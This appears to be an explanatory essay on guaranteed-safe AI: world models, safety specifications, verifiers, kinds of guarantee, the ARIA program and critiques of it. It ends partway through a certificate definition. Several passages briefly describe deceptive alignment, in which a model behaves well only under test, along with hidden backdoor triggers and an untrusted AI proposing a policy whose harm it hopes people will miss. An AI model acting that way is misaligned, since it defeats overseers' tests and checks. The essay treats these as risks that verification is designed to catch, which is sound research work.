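# How strong a guarantee? Disagreements among proponents of guaranteed-safe AI

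## The coalition and its shared framework

Guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) is a family of AI safety research programs that aim to build AI systems with a quantitative guarantee about their behavior that outsiders can check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named and defined the family. The paper has seventeen authors from thirteen institutions, among them the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and several specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish what a program will do.

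AI developers mostly judge safety by testing a finished system and repairing the faults they find. Proponents of guaranteed-safe (GS) AI want a stated limit on the chance of failure, with the assumptions behind it written down, which is closer to what engineers provide for an aircraft or a nuclear plant. They agree on the parts that such a guarantee needs but not on how to build them, and the guarantees that different proponents pursue vary a good deal in strength and scope.

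### Proofs and proof checkers

Formal verification starts from a program and a precise statement of what the program should do. For example, a program might start a running total at zero and add each whole number from 1 to n. The property to prove is that, for every n, the final total equals n(n + 1)/2. Running the program with n = 4 correctly gives 10, but a tester could try a million more values and still not rule out a failure at some untested value.

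A proof covers all the values at once. This one shows that after i additions, the total always equals i(i + 1)/2. Before the first addition, i and the total are both 0, so the formula holds. If it holds after i additions, adding i + 1 brings the total to i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which simplifies to (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i, so it still holds after the next addition. The program stops after n additions, when the total is n(n + 1)/2, which is the property to be proved.

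Somebody had to think of that intermediate statement, and for a real program with thousands of lines, finding the right statements can occupy specialists for years. Checking the result is far easier. A proof checker confirms that each line of the finished proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, which takes no ingenuity. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the difference between finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle, and they point to a checker that needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Much of GS AI depends on this asymmetry. It suggests that people could use a powerful AI system that nobody trusts by having it search for the proof and relying only on the checker.

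The small proof above also assumes that the total can be any whole number, however large. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a largest value of 2,147,483,647. At n = 65,536 the true sum is 2,147,516,416, so the program fails on such a machine. The proof is still valid, but it applies to a mathematical description of the machine that omits this limit. Every guarantee in GS AI likewise depends on the accuracy of a mathematical description, usually one far more complicated than this arithmetic.

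### World model, specification, verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues build their framework from three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its environment. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which behaviors or outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* is a procedure that establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier can check only how outputs relate to inputs, for example that a controller never sends a motor more than a certain voltage. To verify that nobody gets hurt, it also needs a model of what the motor does at that voltage and how that affects people nearby.

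In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a podcast interview with co-authors Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, the host applied the scheme to a self-driving car, and Goldhaber accepted the illustration. A neural network trained on driving data turns camera images into commands to steer, brake or accelerate, but nobody understands its inner workings. A separate world model uses Newtonian physics to represent nearby objects, including their positions and momentum. The specification rules out collisions and limits acceleration. When the network proposes a command, the verifier uses the world model to work out the consequences, and the car carries out the command only if they stay within the specification. Otherwise, the car slows down or pulls over.

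Simulating a single future in this way would not be a proof, because a full verifier has to cover every future that the world model allows. But the example does show that the guarantee comes from the three components, which Ammann described as a gate between the AI system and the world. The network may well contain its own world model, but the guarantee does not depend on it, and the framework applies regardless of how the network was built or trained.

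Ammann mentioned a further layer that the paper calls deployment infrastructure. Once the system is running, monitors compare what happens with what the world model predicted, and a simpler, more cautious backup takes over if the two diverge. According to Ammann, the authors differ in how much weight they give this layer. It matters most to those who expect their world models to be wrong in places.

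### The definition in symbols

Dalrymple and colleagues state the definition formally in an appendix. It begins with three sets: A, the actions available to the system; S, the possible states of the world; and O, the observations the system can receive. For any set X, Δ(X) is the set of all probability distributions over X, and P(X) is the set of all subsets of X.

- A policy π is a function (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A). It takes the history of observations and actions so far, ending with the latest observation, and returns a probability for each possible next action. The star means that the history can have any length.
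- A world model m is a function S × A → P(Δ(O × S)). It takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what the system observes next and what state the world is in next.
- A safety specification ψ is a function Π × M → [0, 1], where Π is the set of all policies and M the set of all world models. It gives each pairing of a policy with a world model a value between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the policy causes no harm in that model.
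- A verifier V for that specification is an algorithm Π × M → P([0, 1]). It computes or estimates the value of ψ(π, m). Since the exact value may be out of reach, it returns a set of candidate values, such as an interval.

A GS AI system then consists of all four, ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

Suppose π steers a delivery robot and ψ(π, m) is the probability that an hour of driving passes without a collision. A regulator will accept a collision in at most one hour out of 100,000, so the verifier must return an interval that lies entirely between 0.99999 and 1. If it returns the interval from 0.999995 to 1, the robot qualifies. If it returns the interval from 0.9 to 1, the robot does not qualify, even though the true probability may be 1. The framework can therefore reject safe systems for lack of a proof, but it must not accept an unsafe one.

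The world model returns a *set* of distributions because people often cannot supply a single one. For example, nobody may know how often pedestrians on a given street step off the curb without looking. If the modeler had to name one probability, it would be a guess, and the proof would depend on it. With a set, the modeler can allow every probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and a sound verifier must allow for the worst of them. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behavior in a similar way: the model lists the things a person might do without assigning them odds, which avoids the need for an accurate theory of human psychology. The drawback is that the more the model allows pedestrians to do, the fewer useful things the robot can provably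 do safely, and at the extreme it can only stand still.

The formula alone is easy to satisfy. A specification that gives every policy a 1 would satisfy it, as would a world model with no people in it. The paper's main definition rules out these cases with requirements stated in prose. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, including too many possibilities rather than too few where feasible. No proof can confirm that a world model does this, so people have to judge it from evidence about the world. Several of the differences between the GS AI programs are in how they propose to make that judgment.

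A simple bound in the paper shows roughly how accurate the model must be. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps in the model, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The policy is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is 99.9% for a thousand steps but about 37% for a million, which is too low to count as a guarantee. Small model errors weaken a proof much less over a short horizon than over a long one, so the paper also considers systems that must pass verification again at regular intervals to keep running.

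The appendix also allows some latitude in the verifier, which may be an algorithm that never finishes but produces better estimates the longer it runs. This stretches "guarantee" well beyond its ordinary meaning and lets one definition cover research programs with such different aims.

### Why the authors want more than tests

Dalrymple and colleagues write that a quantitative safety case, at its simplest, could consist of tests alone. If an autonomous car covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This test gives only modest confidence, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass it about 37% of the time. Reaching 95% confidence takes three million miles without an intervention. Dalrymple and colleagues worry instead that the roads may change after the test. Other drivers may start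 to behave more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the inference would then no longer hold.

The same problem is more severe for advanced AI. A widely deployed system will change the world, so its later inputs will differ from anything its testers tried. Some users will also look for inputs that break it. The paper notes that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, and that users found ways around its safeguards within a day. A saboteur could plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behavior, that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. The paper treats *deceptive alignment* as the most troubling case. A deceptively aligned system picks up on the features that distinguish a test from real use and behaves well only in the test. More tests of the same kind would not expose such a system, because it would behave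 well in those too.

The paper's preferred comparison is with civil engineering. It reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the claim that theory can prevent failures that trial and error did not. It is weaker evidence that AI safety will progress the same way, because bridge builders could draw on a mature physics of loads and materials, and no comparable theory exists for the behavior of crowds or economies.

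The obvious objection to GS AI as a whole is also that the world may be too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the appropriate amount. They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least lets critics examine them. This second point seems right, and testers have no good reply to it.

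Their boldest answer is that an AI system capable of endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This argument is not enough, because a system that finds one harmful plan only has to predict the results of that plan, while a verifier has to bound the results of everything the system might do. Even if a neural network contains an accurate model, people may not be able to read it, and a verifier may not be able to reason about it. These proponents concede that interpretability and predictive accuracy may conflict in some cases.

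### Bletchley and the seven agendas

The coalition formed around the AI safety summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the paper's acknowledgements, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple (known as davidad) write that at the summit they "obtained common knowledge of their AI safety agendas' similarities", and they call this a key cause of the paper. Goldhaber, who was then at FAR AI, an organization that incubates safety research, gave The Cognitive Revolution a similar account. He was struck that senior researchers had arrived at a common framework at least partly independently. He and Ammann coordinated the project and ran a series of workshops to work out how the agendas overlapped and differed.

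The independence was only partial. Dalrymple credits an earlier proposal by Eric Drexler, the Open Agency Model, with the idea of assigning specification, problem-solving and solution-checking to separate parts of a system. Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part design back further, to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

The paper names seven agendas as central examples of GS AI, and five of them were in print before the summit. The earliest is Christian Szegedy's 2020 proposal to have machines translate human mathematics into a formal language and prove theorems in it, which would give the verifier much of its power. Jeannette Wing's article on trustworthy AI (2021) and the work of Sanjit Seshia and colleagues on verified AI (2022) come out of formal methods. One aim of Seshia's group is to break a proof about a whole system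 into smaller proofs about its parts. Russell's program of "provably beneficial" AI (2022) concerns the specification. A related formalism he helped develop treats human and machine as players with a shared goal that only the human knows, so the machine must learn it from the human. The other three agendas come from Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), Dalrymple (2024) and Bengio (2024).

Ammann suggested in the interview that these people were united less by a technique than by a higher expectation of what safety research should deliver. She added that the authors hold differing views on how to implement the shared architecture. The participants themselves therefore say they disagree, but the details mostly have to be worked out by comparing their publications.

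### Four programs and one portfolio

Four programs stand out in that comparison. The labels below describe the guarantee each one pursues, and many people contribute to more than one program.

The *world-model camp* wants to verify an AI system's policy against an explicit mathematical model of the setting it will operate in. Its main figures are Dalrymple and Ammann, and it is based in the Safeguarded AI program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA quotes Dalrymple as aiming for a workflow in which general-purpose AI helps build narrower systems that can carry guarantees in high-risk uses. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann has since taken over as program director, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and the program now focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity.

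Tegmark and Omohundro lead the *hardware camp*. They want machines to run only code that comes with a proof of compliance, on chips built to reveal tampering, so that the guarantee also covers the physical device.

In the *Bayesian camp*, Bengio and his collaborators want to train an AI that weights many possible theories of the world in proportion to the evidence and uses them to estimate how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio first called this a cautious scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea under the name Scientist AI and argues that accurate prediction leads to honesty, and honesty to safety.

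The *bounded-target camp* proves things about limited pieces of software, increasingly software written by AI, and mostly leaves out the wider world. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several such ventures. One, &Truth, plans to prove AI-generated programs correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Clark Barrett, a co-author of the 2024 paper, is among the people behind it.

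Dalrymple and colleagues call their approaches "a portfolio of complementary R&D efforts" and grant that GS AI may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees. A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro had subtitled their paper *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. The portfolio description is ambiguous. "Portfolio" can mean that the four programs are rival bets, which a prudent funder would back together because some will fail. They could then all deserve support even if they were incompatible. "Complementary" suggests parts of one system, with verified software running on tamper-evident chips under a policy checked against a world model. That would require each program to produce a kind of guarantee that another can use, which depends on what each one proves and assumes.

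## Three kinds of guarantee under one definition

Whether one program can build on another's guarantee depends partly on the logical form of each guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) distinguishes three forms, with examples from an engineered system. A yes-or-no proof might establish that subsystems A and B never run at the same time. A sound bound might establish that subsystem C has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C during its operation. An asymptotic guarantee would establish only that a computation estimating this chance will converge on the right answer if it runs long enough. The computation's current estimate may also be 1%, and an engineer could mistake it for a sound bound, but nobody has proved that the true chance is that low.

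### What each form lets a user conclude

Suppose a policy π operates in a world model m. A run is one complete course of events that m allows. Since m may leave some probabilities open, it generally allows many probability distributions over runs. Let μ stand for one of these distributions and μ(harm) for the probability it gives to a harmful run. The three forms are then:

- Yes-or-no proof: every run that m allows is harmless.
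- Sound bound: for every distribution μ that m allows, μ(harm) ≤ b, where b is a known number such as 0.01.
- Asymptotic guarantee: for every margin δ > 0 there is a time T such that, for every t ≥ T, the estimate pₜ lies within δ of p. Here p is the highest value of μ(harm) that m allows, and pₜ is the estimate after t steps of computation.

A yes-or-no proof lets a user conclude that no harm will occur, provided that the model is right. This is the most demanding kind of guarantee, because the proof is impossible if the model allows even one harmful run, however improbable. For example, if the model allows a one-in-a-trillion chance that a brake cable snaps and causes a collision, nobody can prove that the car never collides.

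A sound bound tolerates such runs as long as their total probability is small enough. It is usable as soon as the verifier returns it. Further computation may lower the bound from 5% to 1%, but the 5% was already a true upper limit. A test result is also a percentage, but the bound holds for every starting condition it covers, including those nobody tested. In its program thesis, ARIA wanted the percentage to hold for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. It contrasted this with ordinary evaluations, where a tester samples a model's answers to a finite list of questions and approves the model if few enough of the answers are unsafe.

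The typical statement ARIA hoped to certify was that whenever condition A holds for a subsystem at one time, the probability of condition B at a later time lies within a stated range. Engineers can chain such statements. If A leads to B with probability at least 0.99, and B leads to C with probability at least 0.99 from every state that satisfies B, then A leads to C with probability at least 0.98. Asymptotic estimates do not combine this way because each has an error of unknown size.

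A user can conclude nothing about the risk at any particular time from an asymptotic guarantee alone. The theorem establishes that a suitable T exists but does not give its value. For example, a procedure that outputs zero for its first trillion steps and the correct answer from then on would satisfy the definition.

The guarantee is much stronger if the theorem also gives a rate of convergence. Suppose it shows that after a million steps the estimate is within 0.1 percentage points of the truth, except with a probability of one in a billion. An estimate of 0.2% would then mean that the risk is at most 0.3%, barring that one-in-a-billion error. This is almost as good as a sound bound, and a regulator could treat it as one for many purposes.

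### How an estimate can miss a rare failure

Ammann traces the weakness of asymptotic estimates to "missing modes". A mode is a region of possibilities where probability is concentrated. Complicated models have too many possibilities to list, so a common type of algorithm moves among them in small steps, visiting the likelier ones more often. It estimates the risk as the share of steps that land on harmful possibilities.

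For example, suppose an AI system that controls a power grid receives puzzling readings. Given the evidence, there is a 99% probability that a sensor is faulty, in which case the system's proposed action is harmless, and a 1% probability that a line is overloaded, in which case the action causes a blackout. The true risk is therefore 1%. The algorithm starts among the faulty-sensor explanations. Hardly any small change turns one of these into an overloaded-line explanation, so the probability of crossing over is one in a billion per step. Crossing back is 99 times as likely per step, so in the long run the algorithm spends 1% of its time on overloaded lines and its estimate converges to 1%, as the theorem requires. But after a million steps there is a 99.9% chance that it has never crossed over, in which case its estimate of the risk is zero.

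Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, since the estimate has stayed constant. Ammann writes that the trustworthiness of such an estimate at least increases monotonically with computing power, but convergence alone does not imply even this. If the algorithm crossed after a million steps, it would typically stay on the other side for about ten million, and its estimate would climb to around 90% before falling back. Independent random samples would avoid this problem, because statisticians know how fast their averages converge, but drawing them is often infeasible once the algorithm has to take evidence into account.

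ARIA faced this problem when it revised its thesis. The first version, from February 2024, was limited to sound bounds. The August 2024 revision also admitted estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they incorporated adversarial training. The related verification method searches for the values of the model's open variables that produce the worst outcome. Such a search is more likely to find failures than an undirected one, but unless it is exhaustive, finding none is weak evidence of safety.

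The revised thesis also broadened what counts as a certificate. For a sound bound, the certificate is a proof, and a checker that accepts it has confirmed the bound. For an asymptotic estimate, ARIA considered using a record of the algorithm's run. The checker would confirm that each step followed the rules and that the random numbers came from a public source that nobody controls, which stops an untrusted AI from choosing numbers that favor its own plan. This protects against cheating, but it would not have helped the grid operator, because a run that follows the rules can still miss the overloaded line.

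### The paper's three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the components of a GS AI system on separate scales, from 0 to 5 for world models, 0 to 7 for specifications and 0 to 10 for verifiers. Higher levels offer more safety if they can be reached.

At world-model level 0, nobody writes down a model, and developers rely on whatever the AI system absorbed in training. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings people cannot read. At level 2, machine learning produces a distribution over causal models, and people check that it gives reasonable weight to models scientists already accept. At level 3, human experts audit the models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of the fundamental laws of physics.

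Level 5, like level 0, has no world model, but at level 5 the verifier must show that the policy meets its specification in every possible world. A verifier can do this for a limit on the voltage that a motor controller requests, but not for "nobody gets hurt", since in some possible world a 5-volt signal sets off a bomb. The top level of the scale therefore gives the strongest assurance, but only about very narrow properties. Even then, the proof assumes that the computer executes the program as written.

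The specification scale starts with no specification. Its lower levels include specifications that a system learns from human judgments, and its higher levels include specifications in a formal language that people can audit. Level 7 would capture everything that people might want in every context. Ammann proposes to specify only which states a system may and may not enter in one particular setting, a far smaller task than formalizing human preferences.

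On the verifier scale, level 0 provides no quantitative guarantee, and the next few levels consist of increasingly thorough testing. Ammann places asymptotic guarantees at levels 6 and 7 and sound bounds at 8 and 9. She gives no number for yes-or-no proofs, but level 10 is the natural place for them. ARIA's description is finer:

- Level 6 is coherent probabilistic reasoning that approximates the right answer.
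- Level 7 adds the adversarial search for worst cases.
- Level 8 requires convergence bounds that hold at a finite time and are tight enough to use.
- Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of violating the specification, with some form of proof certificate.

ARIA counted levels 7, 8 and 9 as GS AI methods and gave level 6 a separate objective, as an ingredient for the others. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, so level 7 qualifies as GS AI but doesn't meet their standard for a strong guarantee.

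The formal definition creates the same difficulty, because it allows a verifier that never finishes and only improves its estimates. The delivery robot, for example, is allowed to collide in at most one hour out of 100,000. If a sound verifier gives an interval from 0.999995 to 1, the robot meets that limit. An asymptotic verifier may give the same interval today and revise it tomorrow, after finding a failure it had missed. By then the regulator has already accepted an unsafe robot, which a guarantee was supposed to prevent.

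The two statements are consistent if the definition only sets the conditions for joining the family and the levels measure how much assurance a member provides. The co-authors probably intended this. But then a user learns very little from the label "guaranteed safe" without also knowing the verifier's level.

The table places the four camps on the scales. The first row gives the levels ARIA itself stated for its 2024 plans. The other rows are inferences from what members of each camp propose, and those members might dispute them.

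| Camp | World-model level | What the specification covers | Verifier level | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model | 2–4 | Probability of harm in one setting | 7–9, building on 6 | Stated by the program |
| Hardware | 4 for devices, 5 for code alone | Rules that code and chips must obey | 10 | Inferred |
| Bayesian | 2 | Estimated probability that an action causes harm | 6–7, or 8 with usable finite-time bounds | Inferred |
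| Bounded-target | 5 | Required behavior of one piece of software | 10 | Inferred |

The camps with the highest verifier levels reach them by proving properties of code or devices, where a yes-or-no answer is realistic. The Bayesian camp addresses the broadest questions about the world and has the weakest form of guarantee. The world-model camp is in between in both breadth and strength.

### From the model to the world

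All three forms of guarantee are statements about the model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a result proved in the model holds in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 100,000 steps in a little under three hours. With ε at one in a million, the bound over those steps is about 0.905, so a policy with a yes-or-no proof of safety, and therefore a 0% failure rate in the model, could fail in the world with a probability of up to 9.5%. With ε at one in a billion, the bound rises to about 0.9999 and the maximum failure probability drops to 0.01%. The actual probability may be lower because some of the model's errors may be harmless.

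If the verifier supplies a sound bound b instead, the limit on real-world failure is b plus the allowance for model error. With b = 1% and the less accurate model, the limit is 10.5%. Replacing the sound bound with a yes-or-no proof would lower it by only one percentage point, to 9.5%, while keeping the bound and switching to the more accurate model would lower it to 1.01%. In a case like this, it makes little sense to spend years moving up the verifier scale before improving the model.

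For a model fitted to data, the value of ε comes from observation. As with the autonomous car's test miles, 95% confidence in an error rate below one in a million takes about three million steps without an error, or three and a half days at ten steps a second. For a rate below one in a billion, it takes nine and a half years. The result also holds only if conditions stay the same after the trial ends, which is the same assumption that GS AI's proponents criticize in ordinary testing.

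Ammann proposes making the model's predictions less specific. A model that predicts a temperature of exactly 43 degrees will often be wrong, whereas one that predicts only "below 50" may never be. She calls this a sound over-approximation, meaning that the model allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. It lowers ε without years of trials if physics or engineering knowledge independently supports the limit of 50. The drawback is a looser bound, as with the delivery robot's unpredictable pedestrians.

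Critics also object that guarantees may hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can still be useful, and describes a design that pairs an advanced controller with a cautious backup. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in states from which the backup can recover. If the verifier cannot show this, the backup takes over. Each proof is much easier than proving that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely, but model error can still accumulate, because a long series of short proofs relies on the model at every step, just as a single long proof would. Ammann relies on runtime monitors to address this problem, but they help only if they detect the model's error while recovery is still possible.

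### Do proponents promise zero failures?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accuses GS AI's advocates of overclaiming. He would find their position much more reasonable if they wanted only rough estimates of failure rates, but he writes that for the most part they believe in "strong proofs that can effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI systems in the physical world.

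Agustín Martinez Suñe called this description inaccurate and unfair, for two reasons. The specification can contain a probability, so a system can meet it while having a known, nonzero chance of failure. The verifier can also fall anywhere on a spectrum that includes procedures that compute a bound with a quantifiable rate of convergence. Ammann likewise accused Dickson of presenting a false choice between complete certainty and estimates with no guarantee, and stated that GS AI does not promise "100% safety".

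The record supports them on the world-model camp. ARIA's thesis, which was available before Dickson wrote, consistently calls for upper limits on the probability of harm. Goldhaber told The Cognitive Revolution that for an AI system managing power infrastructure, he would expect a statement such as a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the specified tolerances. He called these figures "calibrated", which is slightly different from calling them sound bounds. Events with a calibrated probability of one in a million happen about that often, whereas a sound bound only has to be no lower than the true risk and may be far above it.

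Dickson's description does not fit the Bayesian camp either, because that camp estimates a probability of harm and compares it with a threshold.

The hardware camp comes closer to promising zero failures. Steve Omohundro, in a comment on Ammann's post, wrote of the need for "trustable infrastructure which cannot be subverted by powerful AI". He proposed that a gatekeeper let an AI's solution affect the world only if it comes with a valid proof, which is a yes-or-no test. Elsewhere in the comment he wrote more carefully of "high confidence", and said that physical security requires models of the device and proofs against a defined class of attackers, so his guarantee also depends on a model. But a reader who sees only the phrase "cannot be subverted" will take it as a promise of zero failures, and a subtitle like *The Only Path to Controllable AGI* does not correct that impression.

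Tegmark's institute, the Future of Life Institute (2023), has proposed a regulatory framework that treats a numerical bound on risk and a proof of safety as different standards. Developers of models trained with 10²⁶ operations, or with comparable dangers, would have to show that the risk of major harm is below an authorized level. For more dangerous models, those trained with ten times as many operations or with the potential to enable artificial general intelligence, the framework would require provable safety.

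Ammann also makes some categorical claims in her reply. She credits a program at DARPA, the American defense research agency, with showing that formal methods can eliminate all exploitable bugs. She also sketches how one might guarantee that a particular virus will not infect a human, by modeling how its proteins interact with those on the surface of human cells. The first claim is about software, where a yes-or-no proof is most credible, although it still depends on the hardware and on a complete specification. The virus claim, which is about biology, is the kind of statement Dickson had in mind.

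Dickson is therefore wrong about most advocates' stated aims and partly right about how some of them talk. If the family includes estimates that merely converge, as in Martinez Suñe's second reply, then it includes something close to the rough estimates that Dickson was willing to accept, and "guaranteed" is the wrong word for them. ARIA itself seems to have been unsure about the word. One edition of its thesis is subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", and another "Constructing safety by design".

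Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where participants drafted the 2024 paper, complained in a reply to Ammann that advocates describe GS AI differently depending on the question. When discussing feasibility, he wrote, they present it as a method for closed, well-understood domains, but when discussing importance, they present it as the rigorous guarantee that near-future AI needs. He acknowledged that these claims often come from different people. He also argued that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This is a mistake if the guarantee is conditional on a model, because monitoring checks whether the model holds.

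His more serious objection is that sound bounds will be vacuous. An upper bound of 100% on the probability of disaster is always sound, and if a model has to allow for everything that might happen in a complicated environment, the best provable bound may not be much lower. Hatfield-Dodds considers the claim that useful bounds are feasible "risible" and wants to see a working demonstration. Ammann expects useful bounds only where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics do not dominate, as in electricity grids and supply chains, and she concedes that chatbots are a poor fit.

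## Policies verified against formal world models

The world-model camp's plan began with a target far larger than an electricity grid. The camp now works on systems such as grids, where scientists understand each part well and the difficulty comes from the number of parts.

### From the Open Agency Architecture to ARIA

In December 2022 Dalrymple, writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked how an AI system could help end the period of acute danger from AI without creating a worse danger of its own. He proposed to separate three jobs that a single neural network often does together: learning how the world works, planning with that knowledge, and acting in real time. The proposal depended on four conjectures:

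- People and AI systems can build a predictive world model that covers enough of the critical dynamics, and some group of people can understand it as well as scientists understand existing science.
- People can name a set of features of the future such that keeping all of them near zero makes humanity's survival highly probable, and accessible technology can keep them there.
- Software can verify policies against such a model soon enough for a coalition of developers to adopt the method.
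- A time limit can keep even a very capable system from locking in an outcome permanently.

Dalrymple expected that if any of these conjectures was false, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible for the third, because everyone would notice if no proof turned up, but much less plausible for the first. A world model that leaves out a critical mechanism can still support a valid proof, and the proof won't reveal the omission.

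The main policy in this proposal might have run for decades and built infrastructure on a planetary scale. Dalrymple replaced the proposal in February 2024 with a thesis for ARIA, which kept the separation of jobs but had a smaller goal. It proposed a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as grid balancing or clinical trials, where an AI controller would outperform existing operations and full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. ARIA backed the program with £59 million.

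The global ambition remained as an argument about incentives. In an appendix to the thesis, two developers each choose between AI with quantitative guarantees and unconstrained AI. Under the chosen assumptions, a developer whose rival accepts guarantees gets a payoff of 0.66 by accepting them too and 0.51 by refusing. If the rival refuses, accepting yields 0.08 and refusing 0.28. Neither developer would therefore gain by leaving an agreement or by accepting guarantees alone. The result also depends on how much profit guaranteed systems can earn, which is why ARIA wanted commercial demonstrations. By May 2026 ARIA considered timely international consensus less likely, which was one reason it changed the program's focus.

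### The original workflow

The workflow in ARIA's first thesis starts with the world model. Engineers describe the system in a formal language, while AI assistants extract data from spreadsheets and scientific papers and propose changes. People review each change as programmers review code, and a version-control system records the history. ARIA wanted assistants of roughly human ability for this work, presumably because only people can catch a bad model. It allowed strongly superhuman systems to search for proofs, presumably because a checker can reject any that are wrong.

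The people affected then agree on a specification. In ARIA's example, the AI controller must have less than a one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) probability of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To evaluate this probability, the model must simulate the same circumstances twice, once with the controller active and once with it idle. Nobody can observe both in reality, so the comparison depends on the model even after the event.

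Next, a training process adapts an AI model into a controller that is easier to verify. When the verifier finds a situation where the controller breaks the specification, that situation becomes training data. Another AI system searches for a certificate, and the gatekeeper runs a small, formally verified program to check it. If the certificate passes, people still decide whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

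Once certified, the controller runs for a limited time and needs a new certificate to continue. A shorter period makes the proof easier but leaves less time to prepare the next one. The grid model also goes out of date as households install solar panels, so last year's proof may not apply to the current network.

### Guarantees from a vague model

Formal-methods researchers use the term "nondeterminism" for Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign probabilities. ARIA's thesis argues that probability cannot replace nondeterminism, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probability measure.

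Suppose a stormwater tank holds 100 cubic meters and a controller can drain up to 10 cubic meters an hour. Under its policy, the controller drains at the full rate if the level is above 50 cubic meters at the start of the hour, and otherwise keeps the drain closed. Nobody can predict the rain, but the pipe feeding the tank carries at most 8 cubic meters an hour, so the model allows any inflow from 0 to 8.

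Suppose the level starts at 58 or lower. If it is above 50, the drain is open and the level falls by at least 2. If it is 50 or lower, it can rise to at most 58. Either way, the level is at most 58 an hour later, and the same reasoning applies to every later hour. The model is useless for forecasting the weather, but it is enough to prove that the tank will never overflow.

The guarantee weakens as the model allows for more inflow. If the model allows up to 12, the level may rise by 2 an hour even with the drain open, and a tank at 58 is provably safe for only 21 hours. If it allows up to 60, the same tank could overflow within the hour, since 58 + 60 − 10 = 108. No policy can prevent this, so no proof of safety exists. All three models are sound over-approximations for a tank whose pipe carries at most 8, but the last is too vague to be useful.

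A probabilistic bound can recover some of the loss. Suppose the pipe can carry 60 cubic meters an hour, but the operator can justify the claim that, whatever has happened so far, the chance of more than 8 cubic meters in the next hour is at most one in a million. A year has 8,760 hours, so the chance that the inflow exceeds 8 in at least one of them is at most 0.88%. The chance of an overflow that year is no higher.

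This last model is the set of all probability distributions that respect the one-in-a-million limit, so the operator never has to say how likely an inflow of 3 is. Mathematicians call such a set a credal set and the general approach imprecise probability. Dalrymple's 2022 proposal used the name "infra-Bayesian", which comes from one version of the theory. The sets he had in mind are convex, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in a set is also in the set. A mixture is never riskier than the worse of the two distributions, so a verifier can often focus on the extreme members.

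One commenter on David "davidad" Dalrymple's post considered an untrusted AI that proposes a policy with a harmful effect it expects people to miss. The hope is that the set of world models is wide enough to include one in which the harm is visible, so that the policy fails the worst-case test, but narrow enough that some useful policies still pass. The commenter thought that meeting both requirements at once would be most of the work, and that a small working example should exist if the idea was sound. By the commenter's account, Dalrymple agreed and planned to produce one.

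### How a certificate yields a probability

The proof about the tank needed one fact, that the level stays at or below 58. A certificate has to do more when chance plays a larger part. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, a certificate for systems that should reach a target set of states without first entering an unsafe set.

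Let x be the current state and x′ the next one, which depends on x, on the policy's action and on a random disturbance. To prove a success probability of at least p, where p is less than 1, one needs a continuous function V that gives each state a number and meets four conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every state where the system may start.
3. V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
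4. There is a fixed ε > 0 such that the expected value of V(x′) is at most V(x) − ε, for every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p).

V works as a danger score. It starts low, tends to fall, and would have to rise a long way before the system could enter an unsafe state.

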